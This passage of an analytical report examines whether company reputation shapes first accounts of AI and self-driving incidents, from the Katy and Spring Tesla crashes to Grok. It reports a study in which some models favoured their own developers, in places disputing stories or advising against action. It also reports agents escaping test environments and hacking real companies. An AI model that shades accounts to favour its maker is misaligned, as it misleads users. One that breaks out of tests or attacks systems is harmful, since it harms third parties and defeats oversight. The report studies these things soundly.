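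A computer program classified 59% of the comments as positive and 21% as negative. Testa and colleagues suggest that denying or playing down responsibility can help a firm at first if the cause is unclear and several parties were involved. This would qualify the advice from situational crisis communication theory (SCCT), under which a firm identifies the type of crisis before choosing its response. Testa and colleagues argue that after an accident with a new technology, the responsibility people assign can keep changing as regulators act and the media report more.

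But this case is weak evidence that Cruise's statements worked. People who comment on a company's posts may be unusually interested in its product, and many of the positive comments expressed enthusiasm for the technology rather than a view of the crash. The program also relied on a list of positive and negative words, so it could count a demand for safety or trust as a favourable comment. Testa and colleagues describe an association between the statements and sentiment, not a causal effect. Testing whether Cruise's reputation affected the response would have required a comparison with another firm that had a similar crash.

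### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether coverage treats firms differently, researchers would have to compare incidents that involve different firms but are otherwise similar in most respects. The incidents should involve the same level of automation and be equally severe, because a fatal crash gets more attention than a minor one.

Suppose, for example, that reporters suggest software was at fault in 20% of crashes with driver assistance and 60% of crashes with automated driving, whichever firm made the car. Firm A mostly sells driver assistance, and firm B mostly runs driverless taxis.

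| Type of crash | Firm A: reports suggesting a software fault | Firm B: reports suggesting a software fault |
|---|---:|---:|
| Driver assistance | 18 of 90 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Automated driving | 6 of 10 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| All crashes | 24 of 100 (24%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

Reporters treat both firms the same way, but anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that they are more than twice as ready to suspect firm B's software.

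Researchers also have to allow for exposure, meaning how many cars each firm has on the road and how far they drive. If one firm has ten times as many cars as another and their cars crash at the same rate, it will have ten times as many crashes and probably far more coverage, even if reporters treat both firms fairly.

A famous chief executive brings still more coverage, which can distort comparisons between firms. Editors may report a minor crash because readers know who Elon Musk is, but ignore the same crash in a less famous make. In a sample drawn from news articles, or from an incident database built from them, the famous firm's crashes would then be milder on average than its rival's. Researchers would do better to start from a list that does not depend on the news, such as the crash reports that manufacturers must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),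 and then look for articles about each crash. That list is also imperfect, because some manufacturers learn of more of their crashes than others.

Even with matched incidents, researchers would need to record what cause each article suggested, how confidently it did so and what evidence was public at the time. More coverage does not necessarily mean more blame, and a negative tone may be appropriate for a terrible accident. If reporters suspected one firm's software more often than another's on the same evidence, the firms' records might justify the difference, but they would not justify presenting a suspicion as a finding.

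None of the studies of automated vehicles described above makes such a comparison. The European review comes closest. It counts mentions of several firms but does not compare similar incidents across them. These studies therefore cannot show whether a firm's reputation changes how the press explains its accidents.

### AI systems as a source of accounts

People can now ask an AI system to explain a news story about the company that built it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether such systems treat their own makers more favorably. It is one of the few studies with direct evidence about named AI developers.

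Researchers collected 206 negative news stories about seven companies, mainly from *The New York Times* and links on Hacker News, a technology forum. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 prompts. Some prompts asked whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the chief executive, and others asked whether the user should boycott the company. AI models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on stance, tone and completeness. Higher scores meant an answer was more favourable to the company in the story.

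Finke and Casper adjusted these scores for differences between stories, models, prompts and scoring models, because some companies had done worse things than others and some models give more favourable answers about every company. They estimated how much more favourable each company's models were towards their own maker than towards other companies. This measure, which they call partiality, runs from −1 to 1. It would be 1 if a company's models always gave the most favourable possible answers about their maker and the least favourable about other companies, and 0 if they treated all the companies alike.

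| Company | Partiality of its models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Finke and Casper found strong evidence of partiality for the first four companies and none for the other three. The effects were fairly small on average. On the original five-point scale, xAI's models were about 0.6 points more favourable to xAI than to other companies, and OpenAI's models were about 0.14 points more favourable to OpenAI. Partiality also differed between models from the same company. For example, it was 0.133 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.048 for the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro.

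Some answers were kinder in tone and also disputed what had happened. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read a blog post about an OpenAI model that had made up grades for applicants to medical residencies, it replied that the evidence did not support this claim and advised the user not to take any action against OpenAI. DeepSeek V4 Pro dismissed a report that DeepSeek had improperly harvested data from OpenAI as an unsubstantiated claim by a competitor. Finke and Casper chose these examples because the answers were unusually favourable to the developers, so they are not typical.

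Anthropic's models were also more likely to doubt that a story was genuine if it was about Anthropic. A keyword search found signs of such doubt in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. The partiality of Anthropic's models hardly changed, falling from 0.047 to 0.045, when Finke and Casper adjusted for stories too recent for the models to know about, which could have explained the extra doubt if more of the Anthropic stories were recent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes warned users that Anthropic had made them, which no other model in the study did.

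The scores measure how favourable an answer was, not whether it was correct. DeepSeek's model may have been right to call a rival's allegation unsubstantiated. Many of the stories were about lawsuits, leaked memos or business disputes rather than accidents, and Finke and Casper did not ask the models to choose between possible causes. Their results therefore suggest that a model might favour its maker after an ambiguous incident, but do not measure how far it would shift the blame.

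There are other reasons for caution. The automated search found only ten suitable stories about DeepSeek and two about Alibaba, so the researchers had to add more by hand. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently. At each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model tested showed the least. This could be because models are improving or because newer ones are better at recognising tests. Using AI models as judges seems to be less of a problem, since Finke and Casper found no sign that the judges favoured their own makers.

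Finke and Casper could not determine why some models are partial to their developers. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for example by training them on documents in which its employees praise it. The tendency might also develop without the developer directly causing it.

A model's partiality towards its own maker is different from prejudice against a firm with a bad reputation. Finke and Casper's method deliberately removes differences between stories, including any tendency the models share to judge one company more harshly. To test for that tendency, researchers could give models the same ambiguous incident with different developers' names and ask how likely each cause was. This would be much easier than matching real crashes, because only the name would change.

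Until then, readers can treat an AI system's defence of its maker much like a statement from the company, as weaker evidence than the same defence from an independent source. Finke and Casper advise journalists working on politically sensitive topics to use AI systems from more than one company, or to avoid AI systems altogether. They also cite an estimate that 9% of online news articles are at least partly AI-generated. Readers of such an article may not know that an AI system helped write it, let alone whether the company in the story built that system.

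## First accounts checked against later findings

Another way to look for reputation's influence is to compare the first account of each incident with what investigators later found, and ask whether the firm's reputation could explain any difference. This works best for car crashes, because the later account of an incident with a chatbot or AI agent often comes from the developer too.

### Katy, June 2026

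On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, near Houston, drove straight off the end of a street where traffic had to turn right. It crossed a lawn, broke through the brick front of a house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing inside.

Tesla's reputation was recovering from a low point. Axios (2025) reported that the company had fallen from 8th place in 2021 to 95th in 2025 in the Axios Harris Poll, a yearly ranking of the 100 companies most on Americans' minds, and had come last for character in 2025. A month before the crash, The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) listed Tesla among the companies with the biggest gains. Tesla's record gave people more specific grounds for suspicion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened 46 special investigations in ten years into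 crashes of Teslas using self-driving or driver-assistance technology.

The driver, Michael Butler, gave the first account, telling deputies that he had been using driver assistance. The sheriff's office repeated this in a statement, which Hemingway and Pereira reported the next day in *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into Texas house, woman killed* (2026). By 22 June, ABC had changed the headline to *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes into house, woman killed* (Hemingway and Pereira, 2026), with a note that it had updated the story for clarity. Other reporters were less careful. In *Tesla in autopilot mode left roadway and crashed into home* (2026), Hoyos of Fox News wrote of a "rogue Tesla in Autopilot mode", which suggests a car acting against its driver's wishes.

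Tesla disputed this on 22 June. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, wrote on X that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, that the car had reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported both versions and said the technology's role, if any, was unclear. By 3 July, prosecutors had charged Butler with manslaughter. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) cited court documents that also said he had overridden the system.

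According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, published on 15 July (*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026), Butler had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Tesla driver-assistance system, but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

Butler's statement that the system was on was therefore true. It suggested, but did not establish, that the system had driven the car into the house, and the findings undermined that conclusion. Some July coverage blurred this distinction. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) contrasted Butler's claim that the software was on with the finding that he had overridden it, although both can be true.

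Other July coverage went too far in the opposite direction from June's. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* stated that the finding "clears" Tesla's software. The NTSB had said that all aspects of the crash were still under investigation, and it does not appear to have published a probable cause since. It has not explained why Butler pressed the pedal. According to The Next Web, he told police that he had passed out, while investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid". The reading would be the same whether a driver pressed the pedal fully on purpose, by mistake or while unconscious. Which of these happened greatly affects how much he is to blame and whether a better system could have prevented the crash.

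Tesla's reputation may have made people readier to suspect the software, but the driver's statement that it was on might have led them to suspect it even if they had never heard of Tesla. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to know how people would have reacted to the same statement from a Toyota driver.

Reputation could also have affected how people read Tesla's denial, since anyone who thought the company dishonest had a reason to discount it. But Elluswamy gave exact figures that police and two federal agencies would soon be able to check, so lying would have been risky. This made his statement better evidence than a bare denial, even coming from a distrusted company. Covering Katy, a local news site, wrote that the NTSB's findings "independently corroborate" what Tesla had said. The findings match Tesla's statement, but they rest on data from Tesla's own car.

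Some of the history reporters cited had little to do with this crash. The Associated Press noted that NHTSA had stepped up an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas. That investigation began with crashes in fog and other poor visibility, whereas the NTSB recorded clear weather and daylight in Katy. The 46 special investigations are also a raw count, not adjusted for exposure such as miles driven.

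The first account remains in at least one public record. On 25 November 2026, the OECD's AI-generated entry *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) still described the death as "directly linked to the vehicle operating under Autopilot". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1552* gives both Butler's claim and Tesla's reply.

### Spring, April 2021

Five years earlier, Tesla had been one of the most admired companies in America, but people suspected its software then too. On 17 April 2021, a Model S left a residential road in Spring, another Houston suburb, hit a tree and caught fire. Both men in it died.

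The first account came from Mark Herman, a county constable. He told KHOU, a Houston television station, that his investigators were "100 percent certain" nobody had been in the driver's seat, mainly because of where the bodies were. Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) reported that one man was in the front passenger seat and the other in the back after the crash. The Associated Press also said it was unclear whether driver assistance was on.

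Elon Musk denied that Autopilot had been on, and Tesla said on an earnings call nine days after the crash that someone had probably been in the driver's seat, as ABC13 Houston reported. That October, the NTSB (2021) confirmed from the steering wheel and the car's data recorder that both front seats had been occupied. According to Fortune (2023), investigators concluded that the driver had apparently moved to the back after the impact. They also found that Autopilot could not have worked there because the street had no lane lines. Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters that the car's data showed no Autopilot use at any time under that owner.

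The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. The car had travelled only about 550 feet before it left the road.

The constable reasoned from physical evidence but wrongly assumed that the men had not moved after the crash. A bad general reputation cannot explain the first account, because Tesla ranked 8th of 100 companies that year, but beliefs about Tesla's products probably made his conclusion easier to accept. If deputies had found the two bodies in an old car without driver assistance, which could not have driven itself, they would have had to consider that the driver had moved.

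There was also some reason to think that people misused Autopilot. In the same article, the Associated Press recalled an earlier NTSB finding that Autopilot's design let drivers stop paying attention. The finding was relevant to whether a Tesla driver might leave the wheel, but it could not show that this one had. People who admired Tesla would not necessarily have doubted the story, since their confidence in its software might have made it easier to imagine the car driving itself.

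A YouGov survey offers some evidence of the harm the first account did to Tesla. YouGov does not name the crash or the year, but its figures run from 18 April, the day before the story broke, to 26 April. A companion article, *Long way to go in battle to convince Americans about safety* (Pheby, 2021), is dated 28 April 2021. These dates match the Spring crash and its first national coverage, so the figures almost certainly concern that crash.

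| YouGov measure | 18 April | 26 April | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention: had heard anything about Tesla | 20.0 | 29.4 | +9.4 |
| Buzz: had heard good or bad things | 9.8 | −2.6 | −12.4 |
| Impression: positive or negative feeling | 14.2 | 8.8 | −5.4 |
| Reputation: proud or embarrassed to work there | 18.6 | 17.9 | −0.7 |

The fall in Buzz mostly shows that people had heard bad news, not that they believed it or blamed Tesla. The fall in Impression is better evidence that opinions changed. YouGov's Reputation score hardly moved, but it is based on a question about working for the company, which people may judge by things other than one crash. Without figures for another carmaker over the same week, we also can't tell how much of the change came from the crash.

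YouGov collected this data before the first account was corrected. People who heard in April 2021 that the driver's seat was empty may not have heard about the NTSB's final report almost two years later. If they still blamed Autopilot for the Spring crash when they read about Katy, they were counting a mistaken attribution as part of Tesla's record.

### Tempe, March 2018

If people simply suspected firms with bad reputations, Uber should have been the immediate suspect when one of its automated test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2017, the company had faced allegations of sexual harassment, lost its founder as chief executive and admitted concealing a data breach that affected 57 million people. More relevantly, it had tested automated cars in San Francisco without a permit in December 2016, and one ran a red light.

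The police first suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Elaine Herzberg had been pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from a crosswalk, and after viewing the car's video, Tempe's police chief said any driver would have found the collision hard to avoid. Trusted Reviews' *Who's to blame when robot cars kill?* (2018) repeated the police view that the victim was to blame and contrasted Uber with Tesla, whose system had failed to recognise a truck in an earlier fatal crash.

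The video made the road look very dark, but the car did not depend on ordinary cameras. The NTSB later found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber also kept the car's built-in emergency braking switched off while its own system was driving.

In its final report in 2019, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent, and it traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors too. The police had identified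 part of the explanation but missed most of it.

Ralph and colleagues argue that reporters covering crashes rely on the police, and the early view of this crash fits that explanation better than it fits a reputation effect. The police had a video that seemed to clear the car. If Uber's reputation influenced the police at all, other evidence outweighed it.

In this case, someone who distrusted Uber might have come closer to the NTSB's findings than someone who accepted the police account. A firm that tests cars without a permit may well neglect other precautions. But the harassment allegations and the concealed breach were much weaker evidence about how Uber supervised test drivers, and no one could have inferred from any of this that the operator was looking at her phone. A suspicious reader could also have wrongly blamed the software alone.

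### San Francisco, October 2023

Early coverage of the Cruise crash largely followed the company's account as well. Cruise had a divided reputation in San Francisco. That August, a state commission had allowed it to charge for driverless rides at all hours, although city officials objected that its cars blocked fire engines. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

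After the October crash, Cruise truthfully said that a human driver had hit the pedestrian first and that its car had braked hard. The human driver had fled, which made them an obvious person to blame. But Cruise's public statements left out that its car had then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, and a video it showed to journalists ended before the dragging.

The California regulator said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging either. Cruise replied that it had played the full video at their first meeting. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the video, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly. The firm also found that the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to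 regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive regulators.

Engineers who examined the car's data for Cruise found that the car had wrongly registered the collision as a side impact, so it moved towards the kerb instead of staying where it was. The human driver still caused the first collision, but the later findings showed that the car then injured the woman further.

A good reputation might have helped people accept Cruise's account, but even the company's critics lacked the information to contradict it easily. Cruise would have pointed to the other driver whether or not its own car had dragged the woman, so its statement was no evidence of what happened after the first impact, and readers who believed all of it could still be wrong about the crash.

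Tesla's statement after Katy was also accurate, based on the company's own data and favourable to the company. At the time, outsiders would have had trouble telling which of the two firms had left out something important. A firm's reputation for honesty can help them judge, but only if they have seen how complete its earlier accounts turned out to be. After the Cruise crash, it was reasonable to ask the company for the whole recording before accepting its next account.

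### Grok's offensive posts in 2025

People were much less willing to accept xAI's explanations for offensive posts by its chatbot, Grok. The company was closely associated with its owner, Elon Musk, who promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. He had also repeatedly claimed that white South Africans were being persecuted, a subject Grok kept bringing up in May 2025.

xAI had already given an explanation of this kind in February. Users had found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said that an employee had added the line without approval, and pointed out that the employee had previously worked at OpenAI. In May, xAI again said that someone had changed the instructions without authorisation, but did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions so that the public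 could review them.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been too eager to please users and too easy to manipulate. A few days later, xAI apologised and said that a change to the software around the model, active for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

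The response was sceptical. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joked that xAI would surely provide a full and transparent explanation soon. OpenAI competes with xAI, and Altman was in a legal dispute with Musk, so his joke is weak evidence of public opinion. In July, the historian Angus Johnston objected more specifically that Grok had started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges without any bigoted post to imitate. If so, users' posts could not be the whole explanation.

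Some scepticism was reasonable, because a chatbot that suddenly raises its owner's favourite political subject is more likely to be following a deliberate instruction than malfunctioning at random, and xAI agreed that someone had given it one. It remained unclear who had done so and whether anyone senior had approved. Musk's views made his involvement more plausible, but they were not evidence that he had given the order, since an employee could have been trying to please him.

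Even if all three of xAI's explanations were accurate, three failures in about five months suggest that the company had weak controls over what went into Grok's instructions. By Kelley's reasoning, a cause that keeps producing the same effect is probably a lasting one. People could therefore believe the company about each incident and still think worse of its management.

No outside body has published an investigation that settles who made the changes or why. The published instructions helped outsiders check part of the July account, but outsiders could not use them to confirm who was responsible in May. The Grok incidents can therefore show how people receive a distrusted developer's explanation, but not whether those who rejected it were right.

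### AI agents outside their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests. The two developers had very different reputations before these disclosures. Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in that year's Axios Harris Poll, based on ratings people gave in February and early March (Axios, 2026).

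Republicans also rated OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, while the gap for Anthropic was one point. If reputation shaped how people explained the incidents, it might have led Republicans and Democrats to different conclusions about OpenAI.

Journalists did describe the causes differently. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems "tunneled out" of their environment, but discussed Anthropic's incidents under the heading "Human error led to Anthropic hacks". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, while someone's mistake had caused Anthropic's incidents.

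This looks like a halo effect, but the incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found their own way out, whereas a testing error left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped the incidents together despite this difference. He thought they had a lack of monitoring in common.

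Anthropic itself had also contrasted its open connection with OpenAI's escape in its announcement, and noted that it had found the incidents through its own review, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. OpenAI did not realise what its agents had done until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reporters may therefore have described Anthropic's case more gently because of what the company told them, whatever they thought of it beforehand.

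The timing may have helped Anthropic too. Its earliest incident was in April, but it announced its incidents only after OpenAI's more serious case had become public. Silicon Canals described speculation that the attention to OpenAI had made Anthropic more willing to come forward, though there is no direct evidence of this.

On 4 August, OpenAI announced another incident, which allowed a closer comparison. Irregular, an outside company that had also run Anthropic's tests, had found that OpenAI's models were given internet access by mistake and broke into a real website. Axios wrote in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that this closely resembled Anthropic's case, and again described the access as a mistake. OpenAI's lower reputation did not lead to a harsher explanation when the facts were similar. But this is only one article, and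 it relied on OpenAI's account just as earlier reports had relied on Anthropic's.

Meta then reported a similar incident and also pointed to an error by Irregular. Because three developers had the same problem with the same contractor, the contractor's procedures are a likely common cause. Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had resolved the issues and was working on new standards for safe testing. But all three developers' models also attacked real companies once they had access. A complete explanation has to include the open connection, the models' behaviour, and the people who set up and supervised the tests.

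Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) argued more broadly that human-built test environments had failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Later, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that the incidents at both firms had gone further than the firms first disclosed. In their new reports, the companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on giving the agents problems that were too hard or impossible. Both the well-regarded developer and the less well-regarded one had first given incomplete accounts.

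### Why these cases cannot give a rate of error

The seven cases in the table show different ways a first account can go wrong, but they are not a representative sample of AI incidents. All are well known, several of them partly because the first account turned out to be wrong or incomplete. Three involve companies run by Elon Musk, about whom many people have unusually strong opinions.

| Case | Firm's standing beforehand | What the first account suggested | What later evidence added |
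|---|---|---|---|
| Katy | Low but improving | The software may have driven into the house | The driver had overridden it |
| Spring | High | Nobody was driving | An impaired driver was at the wheel |
| Tempe | Low | The pedestrian was to blame | Failures by the operator and Uber |
| San Francisco | Divided | Another driver was to blame | The Cruise car then dragged the woman |
| Grok | Divided | Someone had changed its instructions | No independent finding |
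| OpenAI | Below the middle of the ranking | Agents had escaped | Testing mistakes also contributed |
| Anthropic | High | A testing mistake had given models access | The incidents went further than first disclosed |

The errors in the first accounts do not consistently follow reputation. Tesla attracted suspicion in Spring, Texas, although people admired it, and Uber escaped suspicion in Tempe although many people did not admire it. Reputation therefore does not always decide the first account. We cannot rule out a weaker influence, because the evidence available on the first day also differed between cases. A bad reputation could have made people somewhat more suspicious of Uber than they would have been of another firm, even though the police account pointed away from it.

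Counting only famous incidents would also exaggerate how often first accounts are wrong. Suppose the first account is wrong in 20 of 200 incidents. If half of the wrong accounts become famous but only 5% of the correct ones do, there will be 10 famous wrong accounts and 9 famous correct ones. Someone who looked only at these would think that first accounts were wrong 53% of the time, when the true figure was 10%.

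To estimate the real rate, researchers would have to choose incidents before knowing how they turned out, such as every special crash investigation NHTSA opened over several years, for all makes of car. They would also have to decide how to treat the many accounts that, like Butler's, were true but led people to conclude too much.

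## Regulators, investigators and juries

Officials have to explain accidents too, and unlike newspaper readers they can fine a company or take its products off the road. They use a firm's past to choose which incidents to investigate, decide what caused them, and set penalties. After the wall crash, a regulator might open an investigation because the manufacturer's cars had lurched before. An engineer reading the car's data might take the same history as a sign that the software opened the throttle this time. If the company was at fault, a court might punish it more heavily for ignoring the earlier cases.

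Regulators and courts widely accept using a firm's record to decide whether to investigate it and what penalty to impose. An investigation can still clear the firm, so a badly chosen one mainly wastes time and brings some unwelcome publicity. A penalty comes after someone has established what the firm did. Using the record to decide what caused an incident is riskier, because a mistake may never be corrected. If investigators rely on the firm's past where evidence is missing, their finding becomes part of its record and counts against it in the next case.

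### Choosing whom to investigate

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known case for treating firms differently in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators start at the bottom with advice and persuasion. If a firm does not fix the problem, they move up to warnings, fines and criminal charges, and at the top they can take away its licence. They move back down when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that most firms will comply near the bottom because they know the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

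California roughly followed this pattern with Cruise in 2023. The state first asked the company to halve its fleet, then suspended its driverless permits two months later. In the enforcement pyramid, the regulator's response depends on how a firm has behaved towards it, which is part of the firm's record. A regulator who relied on reputation instead might start too harshly with an unpopular firm and too leniently with an admired one.

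Before the Katy crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was already investigating Tesla. According to the Associated Press, the agency opened an investigation in 2025 into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology. Reports of similar failures by the same technology are a much better reason to investigate a company than its place in an opinion poll.

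Selective investigation can make a firm's products look more dangerous than they are. Suppose firms C and D each have 100 incidents, 20 of which were caused by the firm's system. The regulator distrusts C, so it investigates 80 of C's incidents and only 20 of D's, choosing them without regard to cause. It detects 90% of the system-caused incidents it investigates. On average, it will investigate 16 of C's system-caused incidents and record 14.4, but investigate only 4 of D's and record 3.6. C's official record will therefore show four times as many system-caused incidents as D's, even though the firms are equally safe.

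This error could last indefinitely. Suppose the regulator has time for 100 investigations next year and divides them between the firms in proportion to the causes it recorded this year. C had 80% of those, so it gets 80 investigations again and D gets 20. The regulator will find the same pattern every year and may take it as confirmation that C is the more dangerous firm.

Some firms are more dangerous than others, and regulators have limited time, so it can make sense to investigate firms with worse records more often. If C's systems caused 40 of its 100 incidents and D's caused only 10, an even split of 100 investigations would detect about 23 system-caused incidents, while the 80–20 split would detect about 31. The even split would therefore miss about eight faults that someone could have fixed. But the 80–20 split would still produce a record that exaggerates the difference between the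 firms, as the table shows.

| Situation | Firm | Incidents its systems caused | Incidents investigated | System causes recorded | Recorded per 100 investigations |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Firms equally safe | C | 20 | 80 | 14.4 | 18 |
| Firms equally safe | D | 20 | 20 | 3.6 | 18 |
| C more dangerous | C | 40 | 80 | 28.8 | 36 |
| C more dangerous | D | 10 | 20 | 1.8 | 9 |

In the second situation, C's systems cause four times as many incidents as D's, but the regulator records sixteen times as many. Dividing each firm's recorded total by the number of its incidents investigated gives the correct four-to-one ratio. This works here only because the regulator didn't consider cause when choosing which of each firm's incidents to investigate. If it investigated only D's most suspicious incidents, D's rate would be too high. Regulators could avoid both problems by targeting most of their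 investigations and choosing the rest at random from every firm's incidents.

The same difficulty affects NHTSA's 46 special investigations of Tesla technology, unless we also know how many similar crashes involving other makes the agency did not investigate.

### Toyota and the effect of publicity

Publicity can distort a record in a similar way, because regulators rely partly on complaints to decide where to look. In August 2009, an off-duty police officer and three members of his family died near San Diego after a floor mat trapped the accelerator of their borrowed Lexus. Over the following months, Toyota, which owns Lexus, recalled millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or be trapped by a floor mat. Complaints of sudden acceleration rose steeply, and many people suspected that the electronic throttle was also a cause.

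NHTSA asked NASA engineers to help. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011, the two agencies reported that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing the dangerous high-speed acceleration that drivers described. NHTSA had also inspected crashed cars, and their data recorders mostly indicated that drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. NHTSA concluded that publicity about the recalls, investigations and congressional hearings had strongly affected the number and timing of complaints.

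The number of complaints about Toyotas reflected public attention as well as faults. In 2010, a driver who pressed the wrong pedal in a Toyota could readily blame the car and had a reason to report it, whereas a driver who did the same in another make might have blamed themselves. The complaints show how quickly a firm can acquire a misleading record once an accident has made it notorious. They do not show the effect of a bad prior reputation, because Toyota was famous for reliability before 2009.

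NASA warned that failing to find an electronic fault in Toyota's cars did not prove that none existed, although the transport secretary announced the result as if it did. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after experts testified that defects in its software could have opened the throttle. The following year, Toyota admitted misleading customers about the floor mats and sticking pedals and agreed to pay $1.2 billion. People who distrusted Toyota had good reason to doubt its honesty, though they were probably wrong about what caused most of the crashes.

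### Deciding the cause

American courts limit the use of a defendant's past to show what happened. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of someone's character or past wrongs when it is offered to show that they acted in character on a particular occasion. A lawyer could not cite a carmaker's fine for mishandling customers' data to argue that the company was probably careless with its throttle software too. In 1948, the Supreme Court explained that courts exclude such evidence because it may "weigh too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant. If jurors would count a firm's past twice, excluding it could make verdicts more accurate even though it is relevant.

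The same rule lets lawyers use past wrongs for other purposes, such as proving what a defendant knew. If the company's engineers had reported an earlier lurch, the injured person could use that report to show that the company knew of the danger. Rule 406 also allows evidence of an organisation's routine practice. If the company had released every previous update without running a certain test, jurors could infer that it skipped the test again. A routine is more specific than a reputation for carelessness, so it is better evidence of what happened on a particular occasion.

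Lawyers in product cases can also introduce "other similar incidents" if they are substantially similar to the accident on trial. Courts usually require closer similarity to prove that a defect caused the accident than to show only that the company had notice of a danger. Three earlier cases in which the same software sped up on a quiet street might help to prove the cause of the wall crash, but a motorway collision in fog probably would not.

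Software makes it harder to judge whether an earlier incident is similar to the current one. An earlier software failure can be unusually good evidence when both cars ran the same version, because their code was identical, whereas brakes wear differently from car to car. But an AI agent may respond differently to the same request, and its developer may have changed the model since the earlier incident.

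These rules govern what jurors hear at trial but not what an investigator knows while reading a log. In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) tested whether knowing about a poor safety history affects findings about cause. Participants investigated a mock workplace accident in which the evidence was balanced between a worker and a tyre as the cause. Some had first read that the worker had a poor safety history, and others that the tyre did.

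Students who had read about the unsafe worker attributed 58% of the cause to the worker and 32% to the tyre. Those who had read about the unsafe tyre attributed 43% to the worker and 48% to the tyre. Professional investigators also showed bias. In a separate survey, professionals told MacLean they usually knew the people and equipment involved in the accidents they investigated, and most thought this knowledge helped.

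This is the most direct evidence among the studies discussed here that a record can change what investigators think caused an accident, though it concerns workers and equipment rather than companies. The students may not have been wrong to use the safety histories, which MacLean considered irrelevant. Under Bayes' rule, a worker who often takes risks may well be a more likely cause than one who does not. Whether a shift of about 15 percentage points is too large depends on how often unsafe workers cause accidents, which the experiment did not specify.

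The students then received one piece of evidence against the worker and another against the tyre. On average, they rated both as supporting what they had already concluded. MacLean interprets this as confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. But many students had already concluded that the worker and the tyre were each part of the cause, so both pieces could reasonably have supported their view.

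MacLean also taught some participants about tunnel vision, an investigator's fixation on one explanation. This reduced bias overall. But people can't tell from a warning about bias how large their own bias is, and students who had read about the unsafe tyre overcorrected and attributed too much to the worker.

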